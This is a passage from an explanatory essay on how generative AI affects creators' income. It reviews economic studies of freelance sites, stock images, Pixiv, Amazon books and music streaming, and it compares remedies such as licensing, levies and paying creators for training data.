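The AI model helps weak creators most, so highly skilled ones work by hand, those in the middle use AI, and the least skilled may make nothing. Yang and Zhang's illustrative numbers include β = 0.6, *c*H = 0.3, *c*A = 0.05 and λ = 0.6. With *X* at 0.4 and a free tool, the formulas give these shares of creators working by hand in the first period. The last column assumes that the AI firm buys all their good work for training.

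| Protection for AI output (φ) | No training fee | Training fee of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 44% | 53% |
| 0.6 | 26% | 39% |
| 1 | 0% | 14% |

The middle column is a formal version of Doctorow's argument, because weaker protection for AI output keeps more people working by hand. In the second period, the AI firm improves its model with existing material and any good work people made by hand in the first period.

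If there is plenty of unused material, the firm doesn't need new work, and free training is best for model quality, creators' income and society as a whole. If that material has run out, free training can backfire because too few people make anything new to train on. A moderate fee then works better than no fee or a very high one, which would make the firm stop buying. Whether a fee is needed in this case also depends on how much protection AI output has. Strong protection makes a fee necessary to keep people working by hand, but under weak protection enough people do so anyway, so free training does no harm and saves the firm money.

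When training data is scarce, a country that treats training as fair use has a reason to give AI output little copyright protection, and Yang and Zhang suggest this applies to the United States. They also find that society would be even better off if the regulator could charge a fee.

Yang and Zhang find that stronger protection for AI output raises creators' income, but their "creators" include everyone who sells AI output, so the finding should not be read as a forecast for illustrators. They also assume that people can tell AI work from human work, which is doubtful given the trouble with disclosure, and that only human work improves an AI model. They say the main results hold as long as human work is more useful for training than AI work. If AI output became equally good training material, the AI firm would no longer have a reason to pay people to keep working.

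Later research supports part of their mechanism. *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data* (2024) studied Unsplash, a site where photographers share pictures under an open licence, and found that their behaviour changed considerably once their work became part of an AI training dataset. But these photographers were giving their pictures away, so lost sales can't be the whole explanation.

Yang and Zhang also assume that AI firms compete so hard that they make no profit. *Market Design for AI* (2026) instead models a single dominant firm that buys the training material. The firm underpays all creators, but the most original ones suffer most and produce about half of what would be best for society. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) finds that under some conditions, payment hurts the creators it is meant to help.

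The assumption that matters most for the illustrator is that a creator's sales don't depend on how much other people produce. In the formula for working by hand, she earns the same whether the card company generates no pictures of harbours or a million. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) found that this isn't true of books. Books containing AI text sell relatively little on average, but there are so many of them that they can affect the market. Sellers publish these books even though they can't claim copyright in the machine-written text.

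## What has happened to creators' sales and pay?

When the greeting-card company generates its harbour pictures with AI, the illustrator loses a commission. If picture libraries also fill up with AI-generated harbour pictures, buyers may scroll past the ones she has already made, and she would earn less from those too. She could use an image generator herself and finish more pictures in a week, which would raise her income if clients kept paying the same for each one.

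Hiring records can show the lost commission, and sales figures for existing work can show the crowding out, but only her total income would show whether working faster makes up for both. Researchers rarely have income data. Most count job advertisements, uploads or sales on one platform before and after a new AI tool came out, and compare a group the tool affects heavily with one it affects little. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design, and the reliability of its results depends on how suitable the comparison group is.

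### Commissions on freelance sites

In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024) studied 1.2 million fixed-price jobs advertised on a large international freelancing site between July 2021 and July 2023. They used data entry, video and audio work as a comparison group because they judged it less exposed to AI. In the eight months after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, advertisements for writing jobs fell 30 percent relative to that group. After the main image generators came out, advertisements for graphic design fell 18 percent and those for 3D modelling fell 16 percent.

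These falls are relative to the change in advertisements for data entry, video and audio. If those had dropped from 100 to 90, advertisements for writing would have dropped from 100 to about 63. Demand also fell more for the kinds of work that people searched for on Google together with "ChatGPT", which makes it more likely that ChatGPT was the cause. The version published in *Management Science* in 2025 keeps the headline figure of a 21 percent fall for writing and coding together.

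However, as few as a quarter of the advertisements on this site led to a hire, so some of the missing ones would never have led to paid work. The data also stop in July 2023, and the same comparison group would be hard to use today because AI now makes video and audio as well.

Hui, Reshef and Zhou studied freelancers on the site Upwork. They explain in Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* that they chose a freelance market because ordinary employment contracts are rigid and cover many tasks, so national job statistics may miss the early effects of AI. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), they found that freelancers in writing work exposed to AI got 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned 5 percent less after ChatGPT's release. Designers and image editors had similar losses after DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out.

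A 5 percent loss of earnings is much smaller than a 30 percent fall in advertisements, but the two figures measure different things. Demirci and colleagues point out that freelancers' profiles can mislead because people who give up drop out of the data. Those who remain can also bid for other kinds of work. The earnings figure therefore probably understates the loss to writers as a group, while the advertisement figure overstates the loss of paid work.

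*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) reports that even high-quality freelancers lost work in the Upwork study, and that Teutloff and colleagues, in separate research, found the sharpest falls in short jobs. The evidence on image work is mixed. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026) contrasts the losses that Hui's team found with the results of *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023), which studied a leading freelancing site up to August 2023 and found no such effect on image-based jobs. The 2023 study's explanation was that image generators could still do too little, but that reason has weakened since.

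The newest figures come from researchers at OpenAI and Upwork, companies with a stake in the results. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) reports that between early 2023 and early 2025, advertisements for content writing on Upwork fell at more than twice the rate of advertisements overall. Advertisements for video and animation grew by about a third relative to the rest of the site. Art and illustration did a little worse than average, slipping from about 1.24 percent of Upwork's advertisements in early 2025 to 1.10 percent a year later.

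Chin and colleagues also compared 63 categories of work on Upwork with what people do in ChatGPT. In 43 of them, the pattern was consistent with ChatGPT replacing freelancers, as categories common in ChatGPT declined on Upwork and uncommon ones rose. The other 20 showed the opposite pattern, and they conclude that simple substitution explains only part of the change. Their analysis is descriptive, with no control group, and most of the figures are shares of the total, which can rise while the number of jobs falls.

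### Sales of pictures

*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) provides a better test of crowding out, because it compares markets on a stock-image site that allowed AI pictures with markets on the same site that did not. In December 2022 the site, which the researchers do not name, began letting artists sell AI pictures if they labelled them. For legal reasons, it still banned AI pictures in markets where they would involve brand names.

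The abstract of Goldberg's talk *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (2026) gives their latest estimates. In the open markets, the number of new pictures rose by 136 percent and total sales by 82 percent. Sales of pictures made without AI fell by 28 percent, and the number of active artists making them fell by 29 percent.

If a market would have sold 100 pictures without AI, on these estimates it now sells 182, of which 72 are human work and 110 are AI. Roughly 28 of the AI sales replaced human sales, so human artists lost more than a quarter of theirs. The other 82 AI sales would not have happened otherwise.

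The site charges the same for every picture and pays artists a third of the net price, so competition can't push prices down. On a site where artists set their own fees, it might lower their prices as well as their sales. Some of the artists who disappeared from the count may have switched to AI rather than stopped work. The measured loss may also be too small because some artists sell in both kinds of market. A photographer who gives up because of AI images of harbours, for example, may stop photographing branded trainers too. The estimates have changed a lot. In May 2025 Goldberg and Lam put the rise in total sales at 39 percent, less than half the later figure. The direction of the effects is therefore more certain than their size.

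Buyers gained from the change. Goldberg and Lam found more variety, and the later estimate is that the quality of new pictures rose by 10 percent, measured by a model's predictions of how well they would sell. Niche subjects, where few people had made pictures before, expanded the most. Human artists were also most at risk in these subjects, because production shifted almost entirely to AI.

### Attention on Pixiv

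Many illustrators attract an audience with free pictures, then sell subscriptions or take paid requests. In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) studied this kind of business on Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime and manga art. They looked at what happened after NovelAI, an image generator that was unusually good at that style, came out on 3 October 2022.

The study compared illustrators with comic artists because AI generators at the time were bad at keeping a character looking the same from panel to panel. By November 2022, about 22 percent of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated, against 4 percent of comics. Up to March 2023, illustrators who had been on the site before the launch cut their uploads by 10.1 percent relative to comic artists. Those who linked to commercial pages, and so were more likely to depend on the income, cut theirs by 14.3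 percent.

Illustrations also collected fewer bookmarks, the site's best measure of viewers' interest. Both uploads and bookmarks fell more among artists whose main subject, typically a franchise such as Pokémon, had attracted a lot of AI pictures. This suggests that competition from AI pictures caused the declines, since a general dislike of AI would have affected artists more evenly. The illustrators most exposed to this competition responded by drawing characters from more franchises and avoiding the descriptive tags that AI users favoured.

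Pixiv's data cover every creator on the site, which is rare, but they measure uploads and bookmarks, not money, and end six months after the launch. About a fifth of the comic artists, who are the comparison group, also post many illustrations, so that group was partly exposed too and the true effect may be larger.

### Books

The number of new e-books appearing on Amazon each month rose from about 100,000 before 2023 to more than 300,000 by late 2025, according to *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a working-paper summary from the American economic research organisation NBER. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) ran AI-detection software on more than 50,000 of the titles. They found almost no AI text in books released up to 2022, but some AI text in more than 60 percent of those released in 2025.

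Readers mostly ignored these books. Reimers and Waldfogel measured readership mainly by the number of ratings, and books containing AI text had far fewer than other books, although the gap narrowed between 2023 and 2025. Much of the gap arose because inexperienced authors, and those whose earlier books had sold poorly, were more likely to use AI. When the economists compared AI and non-AI books by the same author, only a little over a third of the gap remained.

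They also found that authors who were publishing before ChatGPT released more books after 2023. In the latest version of the paper, retitled *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), these authors' output of books without AI text was stable.

But an author can keep publishing while earning less from each book. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* measures earnings using 14,419 self-published novels in popular genres that went on sale on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. One of the five biggest publishers supplied the daily sales data. Novels in which software flagged more than a quarter of the text as AI-generated made up 20 percent of the titles and 12 percent of the sales. Their share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 percent by the spring of 2026.

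The researchers then compared what novels earned up to the end of their first 90 days on sale. Between the 2023 and 2025 releases, revenue per book fell in six of eight genres. Among novels with no detected AI text, it fell in seven of the eight, so the decline was not only a matter of AI books lowering the average. These novels earned 35 percent more in the remaining genre, fantasy, supernatural and horror, where AI text appeared latest and was least common.

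Price-cutting doesn't seem to explain the fall. Between early 2023 and early 2026, quarterly revenue across the sample grew 8.9-fold and the number of copies sold grew 7.3-fold, so the average price of a copy rose by about a fifth. The number of titles with any sales grew 19.2-fold, so sales were spread across more books, and the typical book sold fewer copies.

The researchers call their evidence associational, because genres differ in many ways besides how much AI text they contain. Revenue per book also rose in 2024 before it fell in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with steady pressure from AI. Neither team measured authors' total yearly earnings from their books, so a writer who published twice as many novels but earned two-thirds as much on each would appear more productive in one study and worse off in the other.

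Readers gained something from the extra books, but economists are unsure how much. They measure the gain as consumer surplus, the difference between what readers would be willing to pay and what they do pay. In January 2026 Reimers and Waldfogel estimated a gain of about 5 percent, or 10 percent at the peak rate of releases. In May they put the gain from AI books at 7 percent for 2025. In the latest abstract they give no figure and write that AI books raised consumer surplus "only modestly". The number of new titles tripled, but few people read most of them, which would explain why the gain was not larger.

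### Music streaming

The evidence for music consists of counts from streaming services, with no controlled comparison of the kind that exists for pictures. The French service Deezer, which uses its own software to detect AI songs, said in November 2025 that it was receiving about 50,000 wholly AI-generated tracks a day. These made up 34 percent of new uploads and about 0.5 percent of listening, and Deezer estimated that up to 70 percent of that listening was fraudulent.

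The two percentages are hard to compare because the first covers one day's new songs, while the second covers everything people play, including decades of old hits. A new human song would also have a tiny share of all listening. The second figure still matters for royalties, since at that rate AI songs would take only $2,000 from a monthly pool of $400,000.

Deezer's figures do not cover composers who write background music for advertisements, videos and shops. Their clients can replace them with a generated track that never appears on a streaming service.

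### Which passages readers choose

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), an earlier paper by three of the researchers who studied Amazon novels, tested whether people prefer AI prose when they don't know what it is. Graduates of leading American creative-writing programmes and AI models were given the same instructions to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 well-known authors, among them Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Readers then saw the passages in pairs, without labels, and chose which was closer to the author's style and which was better written. The readers were 28 of the creative-writing graduates, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated members of the public.

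In a second round, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT, meaning they trained it further on a small set of texts, in this case one author's complete works. They did this separately for 30 authors. The table shows how often readers chose the AI passage. The percentages for the models that only received instructions were converted from the paper's odds ratios.

| AI passage from | Judged on | Expert readers | General readers |
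|---|---|---|---|
| A model given instructions only | Style | 29% | 51% |
| A model given instructions only | Quality | 27% | 57% |
| ChatGPT tuned on the author's works | Style | 74% | 80% |
| ChatGPT tuned on the author's works | Quality | 58% | 70% |

The headline odds ratios, such as 8.16 for experts judging style, sound more dramatic than the 74 percent they correspond to, but the change is still large. On style, experts rejected the AI passages about 70 percent of the time at first, then chose them about 70 percent of the time once the model had trained on the author's books. Their judgments of quality changed less, from a clear preference for the human passages to a modest one for the AI passages.

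Tuning a model and generating enough raw text for a novel cost a median of $81 per author. Chakrabarty and colleagues put this at about 0.3 percent of what the writers in the study would charge, which implies a fee of around $27,000. The $81 excludes turning the raw text into a coherent novel, which could take a person months.

The human competitors were also imitators, so the experiment shows that a tuned model can beat a trained writer at sounding like Han Kang, but not that readers would choose it over Han Kang. Nobody paid for anything, and liking a 450-word passage doesn't mean a reader would finish a novel. However, the models date from 2024, and newer ones may need less help to write well.

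In the experiment, the best detector, Pangram, recognised 97 percent of the passages from models that had only received instructions but just 3 percent of those from the tuned models. Both teams studying Amazon relied on Pangram, so some of the books they counted as human-written may contain AI text.

### Creators who post less

AI developers need new human work, and creators may stop providing it. The best evidence comes from Unsplash, a site where photographers give their pictures away. In August 2020, it released 25,000 nature pictures as a dataset that companies could use to train AI. *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data* compares photographers whose work was in the dataset with those whose work was not.

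Photographers in the dataset were more likely to leave the site, and those who stayed uploaded about 40 percent fewer pictures a month. Professionals cut back more than amateurs, and people with several pictures in the dataset cut back almost twice as much as people with one. The effect grew about two years later, when capable image generators became widely known. The researchers could check Instagram for some of the photographers and found no such change there, so these photographers had not given up photography.

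The researchers estimate that the supply of new pictures would have halved if Unsplash had opened its whole catalogue to commercial AI research. This extrapolates from one site, and the photographers were probably among the better ones, because editors had picked the pictures in the dataset. Kim and colleagues found that the top 1 percent of Pixiv illustrators by number of uploads reacted much more strongly than the rest, and they warn that studies of prominent creators may overstate the average effect. They estimate a cut of about a tenth, a quarter of the cut estimated for the Unsplash photographers, but their figure measures the response to a new competitor and not to being in a training set.

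Creators who withhold their work have not necessarily lost income. The Unsplash photographers' reaction shows that many creators object to supplying AI firms for free, or fear what the firms will do with the pictures. It also gives developers a reason to care about creators' terms.

### Creators who use AI

Some creators use AI to produce more. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) describes interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, many working for foreign clients through online platforms. Twenty-one used AI in their work. Sixteen, including 13 of those users, said it was replacing tasks, jobs or demand for people. A graphic designer said that AI takes at most 15 minutes to make a logo that used to take three to five days. He gains from this only while clients keep paying him for three days of work, and competing designers can use the same tool.

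Some evidence suggests that clients will pay more for certain kinds of AI work. On Upwork, job ads that ask for AI skills or tools offer fixed budgets about 52 percent higher than other ads in the same category and month, according to Chin and colleagues. These budgets are offers rather than actual payments, and they may be higher because the projects are bigger.

Some self-published novelists have done well using AI. Of 385 authors in the Amazon study who kept releasing novels with a lot of AI text, 287 published more often than before they started. One author's eight AI-heavy novels brought in $1.7 million, before Amazon's share, within a year of the first. But results from the best-paid quarter of a market are weak evidence about the rest, and most AI-heavy books sold few copies. In an April 2025 survey of 1,229 mainly self-published authors, cited by Reimers and Waldfogel, 45 percent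 used AI and 48 percent neither used it nor planned to. More than three-quarters of the non-users thought it was unethical.

On Pixiv, the gains went almost entirely to newcomers. Fewer than one in 200 established illustrators switched mainly to AI, and illustrators who joined after the launch posted about 90 percent of the AI pictures. The newcomers who relied on AI uploaded around 15 pictures a month, about ten times as many as established illustrators. Goldberg and Lam likewise found that many new artists entered the stock-image market once the site allowed AI. This benefits people who could not draw and can now sell pictures, but it does not help the illustrators whose sales they took.

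### Surveys and forecasts from creators' organisations

Creators' organisations report heavier losses than most of the economists do. In January 2024 the Society of Authors, a British trade union for writers, illustrators and translators, surveyed its members. About 800 answered, and 26 percent of the illustrators and 36 percent of the translators said they had already lost work to generative AI. Members who had lost work had more reason to reply, and freelancers seldom know why a client stopped hiring them. But a survey can cover private commissions, which never appear on freelance sites and provide most of many illustrators' income.

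In December 2024, CISAC, the international federation of societies that collect royalties for creators, published a forecast by the consultancy PMP Strategy. It estimated that 24 percent of music creators' income and 21 percent of audiovisual creators' income would be at risk by 2028. The forecast depends on assumptions about how fast AI output will grow and how much human work it will replace, and CISAC was campaigning for AI firms to pay. A year later, Deezer's listening figures did not yet show streaming losses on that scale.

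### Does the loss come from training on the creators' own works?

A critic who argues on copyright grounds that AI firms take value from an illustrator's pictures without paying has to show that training on those pictures contributed to her loss, not just that she lost money. If the card company could have got equally good harbour pictures from a generator that wasn't trained on her work, she lost income to a cheap new technology rather than to the use of her pictures. Because of what they compare, none of the studies settles whether training contributed to creators' losses.

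| Evidence | What separated the groups | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Freelance advertisements (Demirci and colleagues) | How exposed the work was to AI | Jobs advertised |
| Stock pictures (Goldberg and Lam) | Whether the site allowed AI pictures | Sales and number of artists |
| Pixiv (Kim and colleagues) | Illustrations or comics | Uploads and bookmarks |
| Amazon novels | How much AI text the genre contained | Revenue per book |
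| Reader tests (Chakrabarty and colleagues) | Whether the model had trained further on the author's works | Readers' choices |
| Unsplash | Whether the photographer's pictures were in a training set | Uploads |

Four of the six studies vary the amount of AI competition. The other two vary what a model or dataset contained, but neither measures sales.

Goldberg draws a stronger conclusion than his data support. He told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that AI pictures are "substitutes for the human-created inputs", meaning the works that developers used for training. His study shows that AI pictures take sales from human pictures on the same site, but it doesn't separate the pictures used to train a generator from the rest.

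The reader tests come closest to linking AI's competition with authors to the copying of their books. Training on an author's complete works changed the experts' verdict, and a developer can't do that without copying the books. But the tests didn't include a model tuned on other authors' books for comparison. Part of the improvement came from losing the clichés that mark AI prose, and the model might have learned to avoid those from any good fiction. The amount of an author's writing used for tuning also made almost no difference. Imitating Han Kang closely presumably does require Han Kang's books, but writing a readable romance may not require any particular novelist's work. The result is therefore strongest as evidence against a firm that sells imitations of one author, and much weaker against the developer of a general chatbot.

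The Amazon study also looked for rare phrases of five words or more, which occur in at most five books on Google Books and nowhere in a huge sample of the web. These phrases made up 45 percent of the text of the 50 highest-earning AI-heavy novels and 38 percent of the text of the 50 highest-earning novels without AI text. Among the AI-heavy bestsellers, novels with more of these phrases earned more. This fits the idea that the models benefit from other people's books. But the bestsellers without AI text also reused a lot, about twice as much as prize-winning fiction, and the researchers say they can't trace any passage to a particular title.

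To find out how training on creators' works affects their sales, researchers would need to know which works a model had trained on, compare it with the same model trained without them, and then measure sales. A simpler study is already possible for books, because there is a known list of the pirated books in a training set called Books3. Researchers could compare the later sales of authors on the list with those of similar authors who are not on it. *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data* cites work showing that language models do better on questions about books in that set than about other books.

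That comparison would probably find little harm, even if training had hurt authors a lot. A romance writer whose books were not on the list still competes with AI romances whose quality comes from the books that were. Liang and Lu's result about large training sets supports this. So the experiment has to leave out a whole category, such as every romance still in copyright, and then test whether readers still buy the AI romances. Judge Chhabria had this comparison in mind in *Kadrey*.

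Critics can point out that no generator would exist without human work, so every loss in the table comes from training on someone's work. That may be a good reason to pay creators as a group. But it doesn't show that the losses come from copying without permission, because a model trained entirely on licensed work would also draw harbours and write romances.

Suno's switch to models built on licensed music is close to that experiment, and researchers could check whether people make and play as many AI songs as before. The comparison would be imperfect, because the new models also drew on lessons from the old ones and Suno limited downloads at the same time. Only the developers could run an experiment that removed a whole category of work, because they hold the training lists and usage records. They have little reason to publish either while the lawsuits continue.

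## Would making AI firms pay protect creators, and what else could?

Nobody has measured how much of creators' lost income comes from training on their work, but lawmakers could still make AI firms pay for that training. Payment might replace some of the lost income and slow further losses by making AI output more expensive. However, an economic model in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Lijuan Luo, Emaad Manzoor, Nathan Yang and Fan Yao, November 2026 version) suggests that payment could raise creators' income while speeding up the loss of their customers.

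### Why payment can increase displacement

In the model, a company sells pictures by two creators and pictures from an AI generator trained on their work, roughly as Shutterstock and Adobe Stock do. One creator's work is better than the other's. Customers have different tastes, and each one buys from a creator, generates a picture that suits her exactly, or buys nothing. The company sets one price for both creators' pictures and another for AI pictures. The creators then decide whether to stay on the site, which costs them something. If a creator leaves, she takes her pictures with her and the generator gets worse.

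Let *D* be the number of customers who buy a creator's pictures, *P* the price, and α the share of revenue that the company passes on. *D*AI and *P*AI are the number of customers and the price for AI pictures. Before her costs, the creator earns:

- α × *D* × *P* if the company pays nothing for training.
- α × (*D* × *P* + ½ × *D*AI × *P*AI) if it pays and both creators let it train on their work. The half is there because they split the creators' share of AI revenue equally.

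If creators get no share of AI revenue, the weaker creator stays only if her own sales cover her costs. The company needs her pictures for the generator, so it keeps the price of creators' pictures low enough for her to sell some. When creators are paid a share, hers covers her costs even if she sells nothing. The company can then raise the price of creators' pictures and let customers move to the generator, and it still has her pictures for training.

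Luo and colleagues illustrate this with a numerical example, scaled here to 1,000 customers and put into dollars. The better creator's picture is worth $70 to a customer whose taste it matches perfectly, and the weaker creator's is worth $40. An AI picture is worth $55 to every customer. Creators receive 30 percent of revenue, and staying on the site costs the better creator about $900 and the weaker one about $520.

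| | Before AI | AI, no payment for training | AI, with payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a creator's picture | $27.50 | $35.10 | $62.50 |
| Price of an AI picture | – | $55 | $55 |
| Weaker creator's customers | 125 | 49 | 0 |
| Better creator's customers | 425 | 349 | 75 |
| AI customers | – | 602 | 925 |
| Weaker creator's income after costs | $500 | $0 | $7,100 |
| Better creator's income after costs | $2,600 | $2,800 | $8,100 |
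| Company's profit | $10,600 | $42,900 | $38,900 |
| Consumer surplus | $9,800 | $6,200 | $300 |
| Total surplus | $23,500 | $51,900 | $54,400 |

In the middle column, the weaker creator's 30 percent of 49 sales at $35.10 is about $516, which just covers her costs. In the last column, AI pictures bring in 925 × $55, or $50,875. The creators get 30 percent of that, about $15,260, and her half is about $7,630. She no longer sells any pictures, but she is much better off than she was before AI.

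The AI pictures cost the same and are equally good in both cases, so the extra displacement comes entirely from the higher price of creators' work. Luo and colleagues prove that payment has the same effects throughout their main model. The creators gain, customers lose, and total surplus, the combined gain of creators, company and customers, rises because more people get a picture that suits them. In this example the company makes about $4,000 less by paying, so it would pay only if the law required it. If staying on the site cost creators more, the company would have to give up more to keep them through sales, and it might pay them for training instead.

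Better AI widens the difference between the outcomes with and without payment. Without payment, the company raises the price of AI pictures, but creators' sales don't change. With payment, it keeps raising the price of creators' work until nobody buys it. In the example, this happens once an AI picture is worth $70, as much as the better creator's. Each creator then earns $10,500 before costs, all of it from payments for training data.

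### How far the model applies

This outcome would suit an illustrator who mainly wants an income, but not one who wants people to keep buying her pictures. However, the model covers a single platform that controls both prices, and most AI developers don't sell creators' work. The developer whose generator supplies the greeting-card company with harbour pictures has never kept the illustrator's prices low to hold on to her, so she has no such protection to lose if the developer pays her.

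The model also assumes that a creator who leaves withdraws her training data. Luo and colleagues say this fits licences that need renewing, or sites that depend on a flow of new work. If the company keeps permanent rights to old pictures, it has less reason to protect her sales. With two creators, losing either one badly damages the generator, but a site with a million contributors would lose little if one illustrator left. It would lose much more if thousands left together, as many of the Unsplash photographers did.

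Some of the assumptions matter less than they seem to. If customers find it a chore to get the right picture out of the generator, the weaker creator could win back some sales, but in the example they would have to value avoiding that chore at more than about $36 a picture, most of what the picture is worth. The rule for sharing the money matters more. If the company paid creators according to how much their work improved the generator, a creator who contributed little might not cover her costs. The model also leaves open whether payments for old pictures would keep people making new ones.

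### Who receives the licence money

The company in the model pays creators directly, but a real licence pays whoever holds the rights. *Intellectual Property Law as Labor Policy* (Tang, 2025) argues that copyright has long worked like labour law, by deciding how much of the value of creative work goes to individuals and how much to firms. For example, because an employer counts as the author of what its staff create, a cartoonist on a studio's payroll would have no claim to a share of the studio's training licence fees unless her contract gave her one.

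Firms and creators do not always want the same thing from AI. Tang notes that individual authors started many of the class actions against AI companies, and that writers went on strike partly over AI. But the film studios' trade association told the Copyright Office that AI had great potential to enhance human creativity without replacing it.

Even when a creator still has a claim, her contract affects how much she receives. Suppose a record company receives $100 for training on a singer's recordings and her contract gives her 20 percent. If she still owes the company for an advance, it may keep her $20 towards the debt. Suno won't say how much it shares with rightsholders, so outsiders can't work out how much of Warner's licence income reaches musicians.

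In the *Bartz* settlement, authors and publishers of trade books usually split the award evenly. Bloomsbury, which publishes Harry Potter in Britain, has 14,087 titles in the settlement. At half of an estimated $3,000 a title, Writer Beware calculated that Bloomsbury would receive about $21 million. Its authors would together receive about the same amount, but an author with one book would get only $1,500. One annoyed author replied that her publisher had emailed to say it was "opting in" to the even split. An author who has recovered the rights to her book can claim the whole award.

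Several people may claim the same book. In September 2026 the administrator told claimants who else had claimed each of their titles and what percentage the others wanted, according to the Authors Guild. Claimants originally had 30 days to settle disagreements, and later got 60.

Publishers can reply that they paid for editing, printing and marketing, and that the piracy infringed rights they held. That is a fair argument for giving them a share of this settlement, but not for giving them training rights that older contracts don't clearly assign.

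Congress has dealt with this problem before in music. When internet and satellite radio stations play a recording under the compulsory licence for digital broadcasts, the law gives half of the royalty to the owner of the recording, 45 percent to the featured artist and 5 percent to session musicians and backing singers. The collecting body pays performers directly, so a label can't keep their share to recover an advance. A licence for AI training could include a similar rule, although publishers would probably start bargaining from the *Bartz* percentages.

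### Four remedies compared

Payment is one of several ways to help creators, and the proposals differ in who benefits and whether they limit competition from AI.

| Remedy | Who would get money | Would it limit competition from AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Individual licences | Mostly owners of large catalogues | Only if the owner insists on limits, such as Suno's download caps |
| Collective licence or levy | Many creators, usually a little each | Hardly, because it adds little to the cost of each output |
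| Collective bargaining | Workers with a union contract | Yes, but only in what their employers make |
| Leaving copyright alone | Nobody, through copyright | No |

Individual licences let an owner refuse or set conditions. Warner could get Suno to restrict downloads because Suno needed music that Warner controlled. The illustrator with 400 pictures has no such power. Sag, in an article for the competition-policy site ProMarket, argues that only large content owners can make such deals. More than 79 licensing agreements were signed worldwide between March 2023 and February 2025, according to a British Film Institute study cited in Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* (2026). Even several times that number would leave out nearly everyone whose work is on the web.

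*Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* proposes to strengthen copyright owners' position with a "learnright", a new exclusive right to license works for AI training. It justifies the right on the grounds that AI can process information far faster and more cheaply than people can. The right would remove the uncertainty about fair use, since a developer would need permission regardless of what a judge thought of the developer's purpose.

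Cory Doctorow's objection that creators would have to sign away any training right in their contracts applies here. Lawmakers could address this by barring creators from signing away part of the payment, as they did for performers on internet radio. But a right that creators cannot sell is harder for developers to license in bulk. Even if the illustrator kept a learnright, it would not cover the 997 cards, because the card company could use a model trained on other people's licensed pictures of harbours.

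### Collective licences and levies

A collective licence is a single permission to use many owners' works. A collecting society negotiates it, collects the fees and distributes them to the owners, as ASCAP does for songwriters. Copyright Clearance Center's *Collective Management Bridging Copyright History and the AI Future* (2026) argues that without collecting societies each user would have to negotiate with every owner, which would often be almost impossible. The Center sells collective licences, so it has an interest in making this argument, but the point about negotiation is hard to dispute.

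The Swedish music society STIM announced a voluntary AI licence in September 2025, and the Copyright Clearance Center and Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency also have voluntary schemes. But collective licensing for AI training is still rare in the EU, according to a 2025 EU Council survey quoted by Wolters Kluwer. These schemes cover only people who join, and small creators often lack the time or don't know that they can. A developer that buys a licence therefore still needs to deal with the rights of everyone else. In other fields, Nordic countries address that gap through extended collective licensing, which lets a society license non-members' work unless they object. A second Wolters Kluwer article on AI considers this approach.

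A compulsory licence goes further by taking away the owner's right to refuse. *Is Compulsory Licensing for AI the Future?* (Plagiarism Today, 2025) describes one that an Indian government department proposed in a December 2025 working paper. Developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed. They would pay a fixed percentage of their AI revenue, and collecting societies for each type of work would distribute the money. Start-ups with little revenue would pay little.

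A study for the European Parliament (2025) also favours a compulsory licence, with a royalty set by a regulator. Under most of the study's assumptions, this policy has the best combined effect on creators, AI firms and users. The royalty encourages people to keep creating the work AI systems need, and developers don't have to find each copyright owner. The study also finds that users would bear most of the cost of royalties. Customers lose in Luo and colleagues' model too, but because the company raises the price of creators' pictures.

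The legal difficulty is the three-step test, the international rule that limits copyright exceptions. Wolters Kluwer argues that a licence broad enough to be useful to developers would probably fail the test. A narrow licence might cover copying for training but not the occasional output that repeats a training text, so developers would still need permission for that output. Removing creators' right to refuse also counts against the licence, however well it pays.

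The Dutch copyright scholar Martin Senftleben would avoid part of this problem by collecting the money from finished AI products rather than from training. *Win-Win* (Senftleben, 2025) aims to remove copyright obstacles to training while still making sure that authors get paid. Senftleben warns that a charge on training makes developers pay before they know whether their models will earn anything. A charge on finished products would reach successful firms and spare failed experiments. It would also apply to a developer that trained in Virginia and sold its service in Munich, which a charge on training might miss.

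### Samuelson's doubts about collective licensing

The American copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson thinks creators have a point "as a matter of equity", since AI firms spend and expect to earn huge sums while mostly paying nothing for their raw material. She doubts that collective licensing can fix this. According to Ho, Nyarko and colleagues (2026) in *At the boundary*, her July 2026 feasibility paper found prohibitive transaction costs in both statutory payments and levies, and unsolved legal and economic questions.

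Her earlier talk, Samuelson (2025), *Generative AI*, covered the difficulties in more detail. Like Carrier and Slater, she doubts that developers could find every owner. Only music has enough collecting societies. The Copyright Clearance Center probably lacks the rights to license on the scale AI firms need, and it doesn't have the files that developers pay publishers for. Owners who set prices together might also need an exemption from antitrust law. Above all, nobody knows how much any one work adds to a general-purpose model, so it's unclear what a fair share would be.

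If a levy raised $1 billion a year and a society divided it equally among five billion pictures, each picture would earn 20 cents. The illustrator's 400 pictures would bring her $80 a year, less than half of a $200 commission. Someone with ten pictures would get $2, which would not be worth paying out if the administrative cost were close to the $31 a book in the *Bartz* settlement.

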